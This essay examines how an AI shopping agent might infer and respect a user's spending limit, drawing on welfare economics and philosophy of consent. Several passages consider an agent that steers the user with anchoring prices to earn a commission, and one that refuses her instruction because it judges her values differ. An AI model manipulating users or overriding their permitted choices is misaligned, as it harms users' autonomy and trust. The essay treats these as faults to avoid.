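If the agent doesn't ask the user what she wants, she can correct it only by changing what she does, which may mean giving something up. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working but listens for longer when the service plays something else. The service has no incentive to play calm music as long as she keeps using it regardless, so she has to use it less. Ana could likewise teach an agent her limit by turning down midnight offers, including some she would have been glad to accept.

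### From feeds to purchase limits

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues apply the argument to shopping with an imaginary smart pantry, which learns from what its owner eats and orders more. It reliably keeps milk in stock. But the owner can't resist Doritos and, as a compromise, has been keeping only a few small bags at home. The pantry gradually replaces them with large bags, then orders more of those, even though its maker only wants to satisfy customers. An agent's estimate of a user's spending limit could rise in the same way. If the agent offers Ana headphones at midnight for $90, then $105, then $120, and she accepts each time, it will keep raising its estimate.

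Even a short promotion might start this. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. The platform's recommender learned from what users did during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. A holiday sale could have a similar lasting effect on an agent's estimate of what Ana will pay.

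Purchases carry more information than clicks. Another video takes a few minutes, and in the model the user may start it without deciding anything. Someone buying $120 headphones spends money, and a checkout page usually gives them a moment to reconsider. An agent that charges a stored card may remove that moment, so approving a purchase would take little more thought than a click.

A buyer can also return a purchase, which gives the agent a second decision from a different time. If Ana often returns headphones she bought at midnight, it could mean that she overvalued them then, or that she undervalues them during the day and is sending back something she would have enjoyed. So returns favor the $80 explanation only if the agent already assumes that she thinks more clearly when she sends things back.

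For many goods, the problem is minor. People rarely buy printer paper on impulse, and one pack is worth about as much as another, so past purchases probably show fairly well what someone is willing to pay. Even for headphones, the two explanations of Ana's behavior differ only for prices above $80 and up to $120, and the agent can ask her about those. Under both explanations, she would want the headphones at $75 and not at $130.

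## Bernheim and Rangel's test for inconsistent choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a welfare test that ranks one option above another only if the person's choices between them never conflict. Ana, for example, would buy the headphones for $60 at midnight or in the afternoon, so it doesn't matter at which time she thinks more clearly.

### Choices that hold in every frame

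Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is a frame, which they call an "ancillary condition". They then define a relation, P*, which they call unambiguous choice:

*x* P* *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

"Never" covers every frame and every larger set that contains both options, so a single exception removes the ranking. If someone's choices are consistent and don't depend on the frame, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

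It isn't always obvious whether a feature belongs to the option or to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision. If a planner has to give a person a red car or a green one, the color is part of the option because it stays the same whoever chooses, so the planner can go by what the person would have picked. The hour at which the person chooses is part of the frame because it no longer applies when the planner chooses. A shopping agent really does choose in the user's place, which is a reason to treat the countdown as part of the frame, even if Ana enjoys beating it.

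Handing over a decision can also change how the outcome feels. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) imagines someone who splits a prize evenly with a partner to avoid guilt, but who would be happier if another person awarded him all of it. His own choices can't reveal this, because he would feel responsible for any of them. Ana might likewise feel too guilty to spend $90 in the afternoon, but be delighted when an agent spends it for her. Bernheim responds by defining welfare by the choices themselves and no longer looking for the objectives behind them.

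### Why P* has no cycles

Suppose an agent believed that Ana preferred headphones *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. It might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the pair it started with. P* can't produce such a cycle as long as the test covers every finite set of options in at least one frame and the person always chooses one of the options, which can include buying nothing.

To prove that *P** cannot form a circle, suppose that *a* P* *b*, *b* P* *c* and *c* P* *a*, and that the person must choose from all three. She never chooses *b* when *a* is available, *c* when *b* is available, or *a* when *c* is available. So she can't choose any of them, which contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something. The same argument works for a circle of any length.

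The proof depends on looking at sets larger than pairs. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a* when offered two options at a time, but picks *a* when all three are available. The pairwise choices alone form a cycle. Under P*, *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, but *a* and *c* are unranked because the person has chosen each when the other was available. An agent that replaced *c* with *b* and then *b* with *a* would make a clear improvement each time, yet the final result would not be clearly better than the start. The proof only guarantees that a series of clear improvements never ends with something clearly worse than the start.

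If a person picks an option from some set in any frame that counts, P* also never ranks another option in that set above it. So under P*, neither Ana's midnight purchases nor her afternoon refusals count as mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, of all the criteria that never rank an available option above the chosen one, P* gives the most rankings.

### Ana's range of reservation values

Assume that Ana would never refuse a lower price in a frame where she would accept a higher one, and that she would refuse to pay $130 even at midnight. P* then ranks buying at $60 above not buying, because she would buy in both frames. It ranks not buying above buying at $130, because she would refuse in both. At $90 and at $120 she has chosen both ways, so P* gives no ranking.

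Prices between $70 and $90 are unranked because her record has no afternoon choices there. She might buy at $80 in the afternoon, and the range of conflict would then start higher, but an agent that has only her record can't assume this. It can establish only that her reservation value lies between $70 and $120, and as a buyer it can use only the low end without taking sides. It would side with her midnight choices if it paid $110, and with her afternoon choices if it claimed that she is better off without the headphones at that price.

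Her breakfast answer of $80 doesn't change this range. Even if the agent treats breakfast as a third frame and assumes she would act on her answer, the ends of the range still come from the settings where she is most and least willing to pay. So the agent can't use P* to identify the limit she endorses.

Bernheim and Rangel turn such ranges into money with two versions of a standard measure, compensating variation. This is the payment that makes a person just willing to accept a change. For a welcome change, such as getting headphones, the payment is negative, which means that the person pays. When choices conflict, no single payment does the job, so they define two:

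- CV-A is the level above which the person unambiguously chooses the new situation.
- CV-B is the level below which the person unambiguously chooses the old one.

If $70 is Ana's afternoon limit, CV-A is −$70 and CV-B is −$120. Any charge below $70 leaves her clearly better off, and any charge above $120 leaves her clearly worse off.

When the agent sells, the safe end of the range is the top rather than the bottom. Suppose Ana owns the headphones and would sell them for anything over $70 in the afternoon and anything over $120 at midnight. A sale is a clear improvement only above $120. Real sellers may want still more. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which one group of students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Among students who had first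 received the mug and could sell it back, the median was $7.12, although both groups could go home with the same things.

How wide the range is depends on how strongly the frame affects the person. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's models, a person compares bundles by

*U* = money left + *d* × *v*

where *v* is the basic value of the goods and the frame sets the weight *d*. If *v* is $100 for the headphones, a *d* of 0.7 in the afternoon and 1.2 at midnight gives Ana's range of $70 to $120. If *d* varied only from 0.98 to 1.02, the range would run from $98 to $102, and an agent could ignore the problem. Bernheim and Rangel prove that CV-A and CV-B always come together in this way as the inconsistencies shrink, under mild technical conditions. For printer paper they may be cents apart.

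Adding more settings to the test can only widen the range. One $135 purchase on holiday would raise the top of Ana's range, and one refusal at $65 in the week before payday would lower the bottom. Present bias can even leave the test unable to rank two rewards when one is twice as large as the other. Suppose someone has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, and can have 10 units of enjoyment today or 20 units in five days. In a straight choice today, the later reward is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14, so she waits. But Bernheim and Rangel show that P* ranks the later reward higher only if it is still worth more after losing 30 percent of its value for every day of delay. That leaves 0.7⁵ × 20, or about 3.4, which is less than 10. The condition is this strict because somebody could arrange a series of daily choices, with new temptations along the way, that would lead her to take the 10 units now. The later reward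 would pass the test with a delay of one day but fail with two. Bernheim and Rangel accept that in such cases the test may be useful only over short periods.

### Who decides that a countdown sale is suspect

To get more rankings, an analyst can leave some choice situations out of the test. Bernheim and Rangel want a justification for each omission, and the one they favor is that the person misunderstood the options. She may have overlooked something, forgotten a relevant fact or forecast the consequences wrongly, as people with projection bias do. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Their choice doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in other situations. On this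 definition, the error is in the person's beliefs about the options, not in what she wanted.

Whether Ana's midnight purchases are suspect therefore depends on what she believed. If she thought the price would jump to $200 when the clock ran out, but the clock reset every night, she misunderstood her options and the agent can drop the midnight choices. Her remaining choices are consistent, though they still fit any limit from $70 to just under $90. But if she knew the sale would be back next week and bought the headphones because she was excited, she understood her options, and the agent should keep the midnight purchases in her record.

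Bernheim and Rangel add that impairments that stop people from doing what they want may also be relevant. Excitement could count as one, but only if Ana didn't want to buy, which is what the agent is trying to find out.

Bernheim and Rangel don't put any one person in charge of deciding which choices to exclude. An analyst can provisionally label a situation suspect if reasonable people would agree that it makes information hard to take in. Anyone who disagrees can redo the calculation with those choices included, and evidence from psychology or neuroscience may settle the argument. This procedure is sensible for a published study of a tax, but a shopping agent would apply its labels in private and within seconds, and they would determine how much it could pay. If it drops the midnight choices, it has to stop below $90. If it instead drops the afternoon choices because it decides Ana is tired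 and distracted then, it can pay $120. A company that earns a commission on each sale has a reason to favor the second conclusion.

Bernheim and Rangel doubt that letting Ana decide which of her choices count can settle the question objectively. When someone wants one thing in advance and another at the moment of consumption, any ruling between the two also has to be made in advance, so it shares the point of view of one of the disputed choices. Ana's ruling at breakfast might differ from her ruling at midnight, and asking her which ruling to respect only repeats the problem. Formally, a choice about choices is another choice situation, and adding it to the test can't produce more rankings. This doesn't give an agent a reason to disobey Ana if she tells it to ignore what she buys in countdown sales, but her instruction doesn't prove which choices are better for her.

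Following whatever Ana does most often isn't enough either. If she does most of her shopping at midnight, that rule gives $120. Bernheim and Rangel object that there are many ways to count choices, and that a rare setting may be the best one for making decisions, for example if it is the only one with clear information. They also consider keeping only choices that are consistent with each other, but Ana's midnight choices are as consistent as her afternoon ones.

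### Is there a true preference to recover?

Many economists go further than dropping a few suspect choices and try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology offers no evidence for such an inner agent.

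Their argument starts with Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he still feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So a choice can depend on the display without being an error, and removing all of Joe's errors might not reveal a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

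Some judgments of error are still legitimate. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more for the same energy supply because the tariffs are confusing have made a mistake. Similarly, if two sellers offer Ana identical headphones on otherwise identical terms, an agent can choose the cheaper seller without any theory of her true self. But there is no such objective ranking for the choice between headphones and money.

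Infante and colleagues class Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to purification, but their criticism applies to only part of it. Using P* doesn't require assuming that Ana has a hidden limit, and it can leave some pairs of options unranked. An analyst can also drop a purchase because Ana misread the price without assuming an inner agent. The criticism applies when the analyst drops choices because Ana was excited and treats the remaining ones as showing her real preference.

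Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a purified preference from ordinary facts about a person. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) recounts his example of someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets them afterward. It seems uncontroversial that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, and we can say so without believing in an inner agent.

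Infante and colleagues responded in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) by describing Joe in more detail. He cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. He weighs the same considerations in both places and reaches different conclusions, and nobody has explained what makes one of them correct. If we ask Joe which setting shows his true self, his answer may depend on where we ask him.

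The same could be true of Ana. At midnight she might regret the limit she set at breakfast, and after careful thought she might still consider it too low. She would then have no single endorsed limit, because her considered answer would change with the setting. Hausman's reply works best for people whose answers stay the same across settings. If Ana still says $80 when asked on a quiet evening, or the day after a sale, the agent has good evidence for $80 whether or not there is an inner Ana, and better evidence than a single answer at breakfast would provide.

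Beck defends purification by appealing to structural rationality instead of an inner agent. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she arrived at them. For example, it requires that a person who intends to reach a goal, and believes that a certain step is necessary and up to her, also intends to take that step. Beck defines purified preferences as those of a hypothetical version of the person who meets all such requirements but otherwise differs as little as possible from the real one.

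Beck admits that there may be more than one such version. Hausman's cake eater could become consistent by giving up cake or by giving up the aim of staying healthy. Beck chooses between them by appealing to widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. This helps with the cake eater's choice, but it hardly helps with a purchase like headphones. Suppose Ana intends to stick to a budget but also to spend $110 on headphones, which would break it. She could drop the purchase or loosen the budget, and there is no widely shared belief that a person is better off with $110 than with good headphones.

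Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, explains why such ties should be common. When choosing between two flats, you might prefer the small one with a short commute after an annoying trip to work, and the large one near nature with a long commute after seeing landscape photographs on the estate agent's wall. Even if rationality requires you to settle on one stable preference, there may be no particular preference you ought to settle on, because your desires may not be precise enough to determine one. Thoma argues that until you settle on one, there may be no fact about which flat serves your interests better, and that economists who calculate an answer anyway commit a fallacy. Thoma notes that Bernheim and Rangel avoid this fallacy because they allow welfare rankings to be indeterminate.

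If Ana's attitude to headphones is vague in this way, no analysis of her history will uncover an exact limit. When she approves $80, she may be creating her limit rather than reporting it. In that case, the circumstances in which the agent asks her matter even more, since they could influence the limit she creates.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, generalize the objection. They sort approaches by how they get from what people choose to what is good for them. Purification relies on an axiom of normative context-independence, roughly that a person's welfare ranking shouldn't change with the setting. They argue that this axiom is hard to justify for people whose behavior does change with the setting. They call this an impossibility result, but conclude only that there may be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent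 choices. Particular cases, such as the confusing energy tariffs, could still have clear answers.

An agent sometimes needs a number anyway. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. They don't object to the doctor adjusting the answers to fit a workable model, which they call regularization, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted. By the same reasoning, an agent could use $95, the midpoint of Ana's range, as a planning figure when it decides which sellers to contact. Paying $95 on that basis would be harder to justify, because the doctor has to estimate for a patient who can't answer, whereas the agent can usually reach Ana by phone.

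### Sugden's alternative

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, had proposed in 2004 that economists stop trying to satisfy reconstructed preferences. His opportunity criterion values people's opportunities to choose, whatever they choose and however inconsistent their choices are. Infante and colleagues connect this criterion to a change in whom economists address. Welfare economists usually address an imaginary planner who wants to do people good. If public officials are instead the citizens' agents, economists should address the citizens, who may know that their choices depend on the setting and still want their agents to respect those choices.

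The criterion suggests that a shopping agent should widen Ana's choices. It could find sellers she has never heard of, negotiate a lower price, or get a seller to hold a $110 pair of headphones for a day at no charge. It would then bring her the offer and, if she accepted at midnight, buy the headphones without lecturing her about choosing differently at breakfast.

The obvious objection is that people can use their opportunities badly, and an agent that knows this and does nothing isn't much help. The payday borrowers who valued extra pressure to borrow less would probably agree. An agent could meet part of the objection by letting Ana restrict herself, for example by blocking purchases after 11 p.m. The option to set a block is also an opportunity, although using it takes away others. The agent would also have to decide what to do if she asked it to lift the block at midnight. Opportunities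 also take time to consider, and few people would want to look through 40 offers for a pack of printer paper.

The approaches give different advice when a seller makes Ana an offer:

| Approach | $65 | $75 | $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P*, all choices included | Buy | Not enough evidence | No ranking |
| P*, midnight choices dropped | Buy | Not enough evidence | Don't buy |
| Purified preference, if breakfast is the standard | Buy | Buy | Don't buy |
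| Opportunity criterion | Ask Ana | Ask Ana | Ask Ana |

"Buy" here means only that buying is better than not buying. If another shop sells the same pair for $55, Ana would choose the cheaper pair in any frame, and the agent should too. Her old purchases also don't show that she needs another pair now.

The agent can buy at $65 without deciding which of Ana's choices reflect what she wants. If the purchase is still wrong, it must be because the decision was hers to make.

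## Frankfurt's unwilling addict and the autonomy argument for asking first

Someone can do exactly what he wants and still wish that he wanted something else. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used three drug addicts to explain how in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. His account defines more exactly what it means to endorse a preference, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that correctly guesses what Ana endorses may act on the guess without asking her. That depends on where the agent's authority to spend her money comes from.

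### Three addicts

Frankfurt's essay appears in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982), an anthology that also contains a reply by its editor, Gary Watson. Frankfurt's first addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain from taking it. Both are first-order desires, meaning desires to do something or not to do it. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. But the craving is too strong, and he always takes the drug. Frankfurt calls him the unwilling addict and thinks he has a point when he says that the force that moves him isn't his own, even though the craving is literally one of his desires.

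Some desires about desires are not second-order volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug, without acting on it, to understand the patients better.

The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same conflict between craving and reluctance but doesn't care which one he acts on. The third, the willing addict, is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. All three take the drug whenever the craving comes, so an observer with only a record of their drug use couldn't tell them apart.

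In this sense, to endorse a desire is to want it to be the one you act on. When a seller asks $110 for the headphones, Ana wants the headphones and also wants to keep the money. Her endorsed limit, which is $80 at breakfast, is the highest price at which she would, after considering it, want to act on her desire for the headphones.

Ana's reasons for the limit don't have to be good ones. Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions on a whim, and not only on moral grounds, so $80 is her endorsed limit even if she just likes round numbers. Someone whose second-order desires conflict, or who buys whatever appeals to her at the time, may have no endorsed limit.

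### The autonomy argument

If an agent correctly infers Ana's $80 limit and accepts an offer of $78 without asking her, the autonomy argument gives her a complaint even though she endorses the price:

1. When an agent makes a binding commitment for a user, it uses her authority to take on obligations.
2. That authority comes from her will, not from a correct prediction of it.
3. Her past behavior is evidence of what she desires, but it isn't an act of authorizing the agent.
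4. So an agent needs her confirmation before it binds her at a limit it has inferred.

The first premise relies on what philosophers call a normative power, the ability to create or remove duties by deciding to. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives the example of a promise to meet for lunch, which creates a duty to be at the cafeteria at noon. Accepting an offer also creates a duty. Once the agent accepts, Ana owes the seller $78.

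The third premise is true of Ana's shopping history but not of all behavior. In Enoch's example, a boxer consents to being punched by stepping into the ring. A bidder at an auction accepts a price by raising a hand. Other people can recognize both acts as giving permission. When Ana bought headphones at midnight, she gave a shop permission to charge her $120 once, but she wasn't telling a future agent what it could spend.

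However, her behavior toward the agent itself may eventually amount to unspoken approval, for example if it buys her coffee for $14 every month and tells her each time, and she never complains. The law of agency has a related idea called implied authority.

### When a correct prediction is enough

The second premise is harder to defend, because we do sometimes act on what a person would have agreed to. In Enoch's first example, an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, and it seems doctors may go ahead because she would have consented if awake. If predicted consent is enough for a transfusion, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough for headphones.

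Enoch considers two reasons to doubt that hypothetical consent ever matters. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone exercises it. Just as a thirsty person can't drink water that would have been on the table, an agent can't rely on consent that Ana would have given. The second is that hypothetical consent may be redundant. If Ana would agree to pay $78 for the headphones because they are worth $80 to her, then that value is the reason to buy them, and her hypothetical agreement adds nothing.

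Enoch thinks the charge of redundancy is too quick. The patient might have consented because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, since her hypothetical consent may make the treatment permissible whatever the reason behind it. Enoch compares this to explaining an event by saying that a substance dissolves in water. Several physical structures could make it dissolve, and the explanation works without specifying which one it has.

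Enoch thinks that whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters. In another example, two unconscious patients would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith is central to how she sees herself. The other is terrified of needles and regards the fear as a nuisance. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the patient with the needle phobia, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, because only she endorses her desire to refuse. He calls the value at stake nonalienation, which means being able to live by one's deep commitments. A correct judgment about those commitments can sometimes take the place of consent.

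Autonomy can also mean being the one who decides, which Enoch calls sovereignty. Enoch asks for the salt at dinner, and his daughter won't pass it because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, but if he insists and she still refuses, she wrongs him, because the decision is his. It doesn't matter what he would have decided under better conditions. So when the concern is who gets to decide, only actual consent is enough.

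Most spending limits are like the salt case. Few people would feel that paying an extra $30 for headphones attacked who they are, so Ana's complaint about the $78 purchase must be that the agent made a decision that was hers to make. Enoch remarks that contracts, too, seem to be much more about sovereignty than nonalienation. The second premise is therefore strongest when an agent accepts an offer.

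Nonalienation matters more for other purchases. If Ana is a committed vegetarian and the agent buys her leather boots at a price she approved, it has respected her say over the price but ignored something she cares about much more. The agent could have avoided this mistake without asking for her consent, by making a good guess about her values and ruling out leather boots.

An agent that correctly predicts Ana's answer can still be wrong about whether she minds not being asked. Enoch discusses an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would happily lend you a book if you asked but would resent it if you took the book without asking. Ana's order history is evidence about whether she would say yes to $78, but it is almost no evidence about whether she would mind the agent not asking.

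Sovereignty matters less when someone can't make a decision. Enoch thinks it is no longer relevant in the same way once a patient is unconscious. Suppose Ana is under anesthetic when an airline cancels her flight home, and her agent can get the last seat on the next one for $40. The agent has a good case for acting on its best guess. Sovereignty may also matter less when the stakes are very low. Another philosopher, Tom Dougherty, suggested to Enoch the case of gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake them at the last stop. Hardly anyone would insist on prior consent for that, or for an extra ten cents on a delivery charge. But most purchases are neither emergencies nor trivial, and the agent can usually reach Ana by phone to ask.

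A person who has authority over a decision may decide against their own commitments. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who is conscious, loses his nerve and asks for the transfusion against his deepest commitments. Enoch thinks doctors should give it to him, and one possible reason is that the decision is his. Similarly, if Ana approves a $110 limit at midnight, the agent has her authority to buy, even though she will disown the limit at breakfast.

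### Watson's objection to higher orders

In his 1975 reply, *Free Agency*, Watson questions why a second-order volition should have any special claim to represent the person, since it is only another desire. The addict might not care which of his second-order desires wins, which would make him a wanton about those desires. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same question.

Frankfurt anticipated the objection that each higher-order desire would need endorsement from another above it. He argued that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson replies that this either ends the series arbitrarily or concedes that the commitment, rather than the higher-order desires, makes the desire the person's own.

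Watson proposes replacing higher-order desires with values. A person's values are the aims and principles they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as part of a good and defensible life. A person can desire something without valuing it. In Watson's example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees nothing good in injuring him, not even a good that other considerations outweigh.

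Watson also argues that people mostly evaluate courses of action rather than their own desires. This describes Ana's thinking at breakfast more naturally, since she asks herself whether the headphones are worth $90, not which desire she wants to act on. On Watson's account, her endorsed limit is the highest price at which she judges the purchase worthwhile. That limit is $80 on both his account and Frankfurt's, so an agent rarely needs to choose between them.

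The regress is a problem for an agent that tries to infer endorsement. If it learns that Ana wants to be thrifty, it could go on to ask whether she wants to want that, and it can't learn from her behavior when to stop. The regress is less of a problem for the autonomy argument, which requires a decision from Ana rather than a desire of the highest order, so the agent can stop when she approves $80.

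### Manipulated and mistaken approval

Frankfurt's theory explains little about where second-order volitions come from. In the introduction to the anthology, Watson mentions the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like the lives it has planned for them. These citizens might want to have exactly the desires they have and successfully act on them, but it would be odd to call them free. Watson admits that his own theory has the same problem. Enoch (2020) likewise starts *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* from the view that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious.

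Milder versions occur in shopping. A seller falsely tells Ana that only one pair is left, and she approves $110. Or an agent whose maker earns a commission shows her three pairs at $200 before asking whether $110 would be all right. She says yes in both cases, but for reasons that someone else arranged. People can also misjudge their own limits without anyone influencing them.

This objection shows that approval isn't always enough, but the autonomy argument requires only that approval be necessary. A flawed approval doesn't entitle the agent to use its own estimate instead. The agent should correct the false claim about stock, avoid steering her with the $200 pairs, and ask again.

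Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get, are harder to deal with. A user who now earns a good salary might still set a $20 limit for a winter coat because she learned to expect little during years of poverty. An agent can tell her that she could afford a warmer coat. Her consent to the $20 limit is doubtful, but if the agent raised the limit without asking, it would be acting without her consent.

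### When the unendorsed purchase is the better guide

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly challenges the idea that endorsed desires represent a person better than unendorsed ones. In one of her examples, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though his official principles deny it. In another, Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry, believes she ought to finish her degree. She grows restless and unhappy for reasons that do count against staying, and quits on an impulse she considers irrational. In both cases, the person's action is a better guide to what they care about than their considered judgment.

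Watson allows for a similar case, in which a person feels a strong aversion to divorce only because of their upbringing and sees no justification for it on reflection. Ana's thrift could also come from her upbringing. Suppose her parents taught her that expensive things are wasteful, and she repeats the $80 figure without examining it, although she listens to music for hours every day and the $120 pair has given her more pleasure than anything else she bought that year. Her midnight purchase may then be better evidence of what matters to her than her breakfast answer.

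Arpaly's cases are a good reason not to treat an endorsed limit as proof of what is best for someone, but they don't show that an agent may act on the unendorsed desire. Huck and Emily acted for themselves, whereas an agent that pays $110 would be acting for Ana on a theory about her that she hasn't accepted. It can instead point out that she wears the $120 pair every day and ask whether she wants to raise the limit. If she says no, the agent may still believe she is wrong, but it has no permission to spend more.

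### Users who don't want to be asked

Many people would use an agent to have fewer decisions to make. If it needs Ana's approval for every roll of paper towels, it saves her little work, and she may start approving requests without reading them.

The argument's conclusion is too strong for these users, because people can authorize others to decide for them. Enoch notes that someone who consents to an arbitrator's authority may give the arbitrator the power to create duties for her. Similarly, Ana could tell her agent to buy household supplies at whatever she normally pays. She would then have approved a method of setting limits rather than any particular limit, and each purchase made under it would reflect her will. So the conclusion should be that an agent needs her to confirm either the limit or its authority to infer one.

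This authority extends only as far as Ana understood it. If she took "normally pay" to mean a typical price and the agent uses the highest price on record, she hasn't agreed to what it does. The agent could avoid the misunderstanding by showing her a few purchases it would have made last month under the rule, and by asking her for a price limit that its inferences can't override. A line in the terms of service about purchases "based on your preferences" would give the agent much weaker authority, since few users would know they had agreed to it.

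Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, provide some evidence about what people want to keep for themselves. They surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, by how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 2.07 for personal finance, but only 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Personal finance divided people, who wanted to hand over the whole task in 17 percent of the ratings and none of it in about 19 percent.

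Respondents wanted more automation when they trusted the AI, had used AI for the same task before or expected to save money. They wanted less when they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. People therefore seem to keep some tasks because they value doing them, which is a different reason from wanting the final say. For example, someone might love browsing for headphones but not care who places the order.

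Participants who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. One asked it to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and report that participants often favored it. But by their own count, only 8.8 percent of the 2,156 answers they could classify explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for the user, while 48 percent asked the AI to carry out the task itself. One person who wanted an agent to cancel a subscription asked only for proof of the cancellation afterward.

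The low figure doesn't mean the other 91 percent would accept purchases they hadn't approved. The question didn't mention approval, and many people may have taken it for granted. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and most respondents were already comfortable with AI. But the survey gives no reason to think most users would insist on confirming everything.

If nine out of ten users were happy for agents to infer their limits, that would be evidence that Ana is too, but other people can't authorize an agent to spend her money. Survey results are more useful for choosing what an agent should ask her first. If most users dislike frequent requests, for example, the agent could begin by asking which purchases she wants to hear about.

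### Norms for an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems shouldn't take a user's preferences as their target. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and those preferences change over time and across contexts, so there is often no single set for a system to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Preferences would still be useful information for meeting those standards.

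For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to be certain about what someone prefers or extend preferences from one context to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. An agent that applied Ana's midnight limit to an afternoon negotiation would fall short of this ideal, whichever limit was the right one. We can judge the agent by what someone in its job may do, without first working out what Ana really prefers. A human assistant who found an old receipt for $120 wouldn't normally treat it as permission to spend that much again.

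The ideal doesn't strictly require confirmation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can learn and act on preferences in narrow settings such as buying groceries, where people usually know how they weigh quality against cost. An agent could learn which milk Ana likes. Whether it could spend her money without asking would depend on the norms people agreed on for shopping agents.

One part of the ideal could even count against letting Ana decide, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. An assistant following this principle might refuse her midnight instruction to pay $110 because she values thrift, much as Enoch's daughter kept the salt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want assistants to respect people's autonomy, so an assistant would need some way to decide between the two principles.

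*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses the same argument and points out that common methods of training language models use a snapshot of people's preferences that doesn't update as their lives change. An approved limit can also go out of date. If Ana approves a $100 limit in the spring and loses her job in the summer, the agent still has her authorization in the fall, but she may no longer endorse it.

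### Tightening a limit without asking

One way to handle an outdated limit is to let an agent tighten it by inference but never loosen it. Suppose Ana has approved spending up to $100 and the agent now estimates that she would pay only $80. It wouldn't accept an offer of $95 without checking with her. If its estimate were $120, it would still stop at $100.

The autonomy argument supports this asymmetry because paying $105 would use authority that Ana never gave, while holding back at $95 uses none. The asymmetry also guards against relying too heavily on purchase histories, which tend to overstate what people would endorse paying.

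Critics could call the rule paternalistic, because the agent restricts Ana for her own good after she has told it what she wants. She approved $100, and the seller is asking $95. If the agent refuses to buy because it predicts she will regret the purchase, it is doing what the daughter did with the salt.

But Enoch appreciates his daughter's concern, and objects only if she still refuses after he insists. An agent can likewise pause once, remind Ana that she set the limit before she lost her job, and ask whether she still wants the headphones at $95. If she says yes, it should buy them. If it lets the offer expire without asking, it has made the decision for her, and she may never find out. The payday borrowers in Indiana drew a similar distinction. They mostly wanted help to borrow less but were wary of a legal limit.

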